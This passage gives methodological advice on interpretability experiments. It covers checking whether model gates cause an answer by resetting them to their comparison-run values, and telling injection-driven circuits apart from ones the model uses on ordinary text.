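The gates could serve more than one purpose, and would then become less active in more than one row. The experimenter should also reset the gates to their values from the comparison run and check whether the answer changes, because their activity might accompany the answer without causing it. If none of the comparisons changes the gates but a concept vector does, the circuit is more likely a response to the injection than something the model uses on ordinary text.
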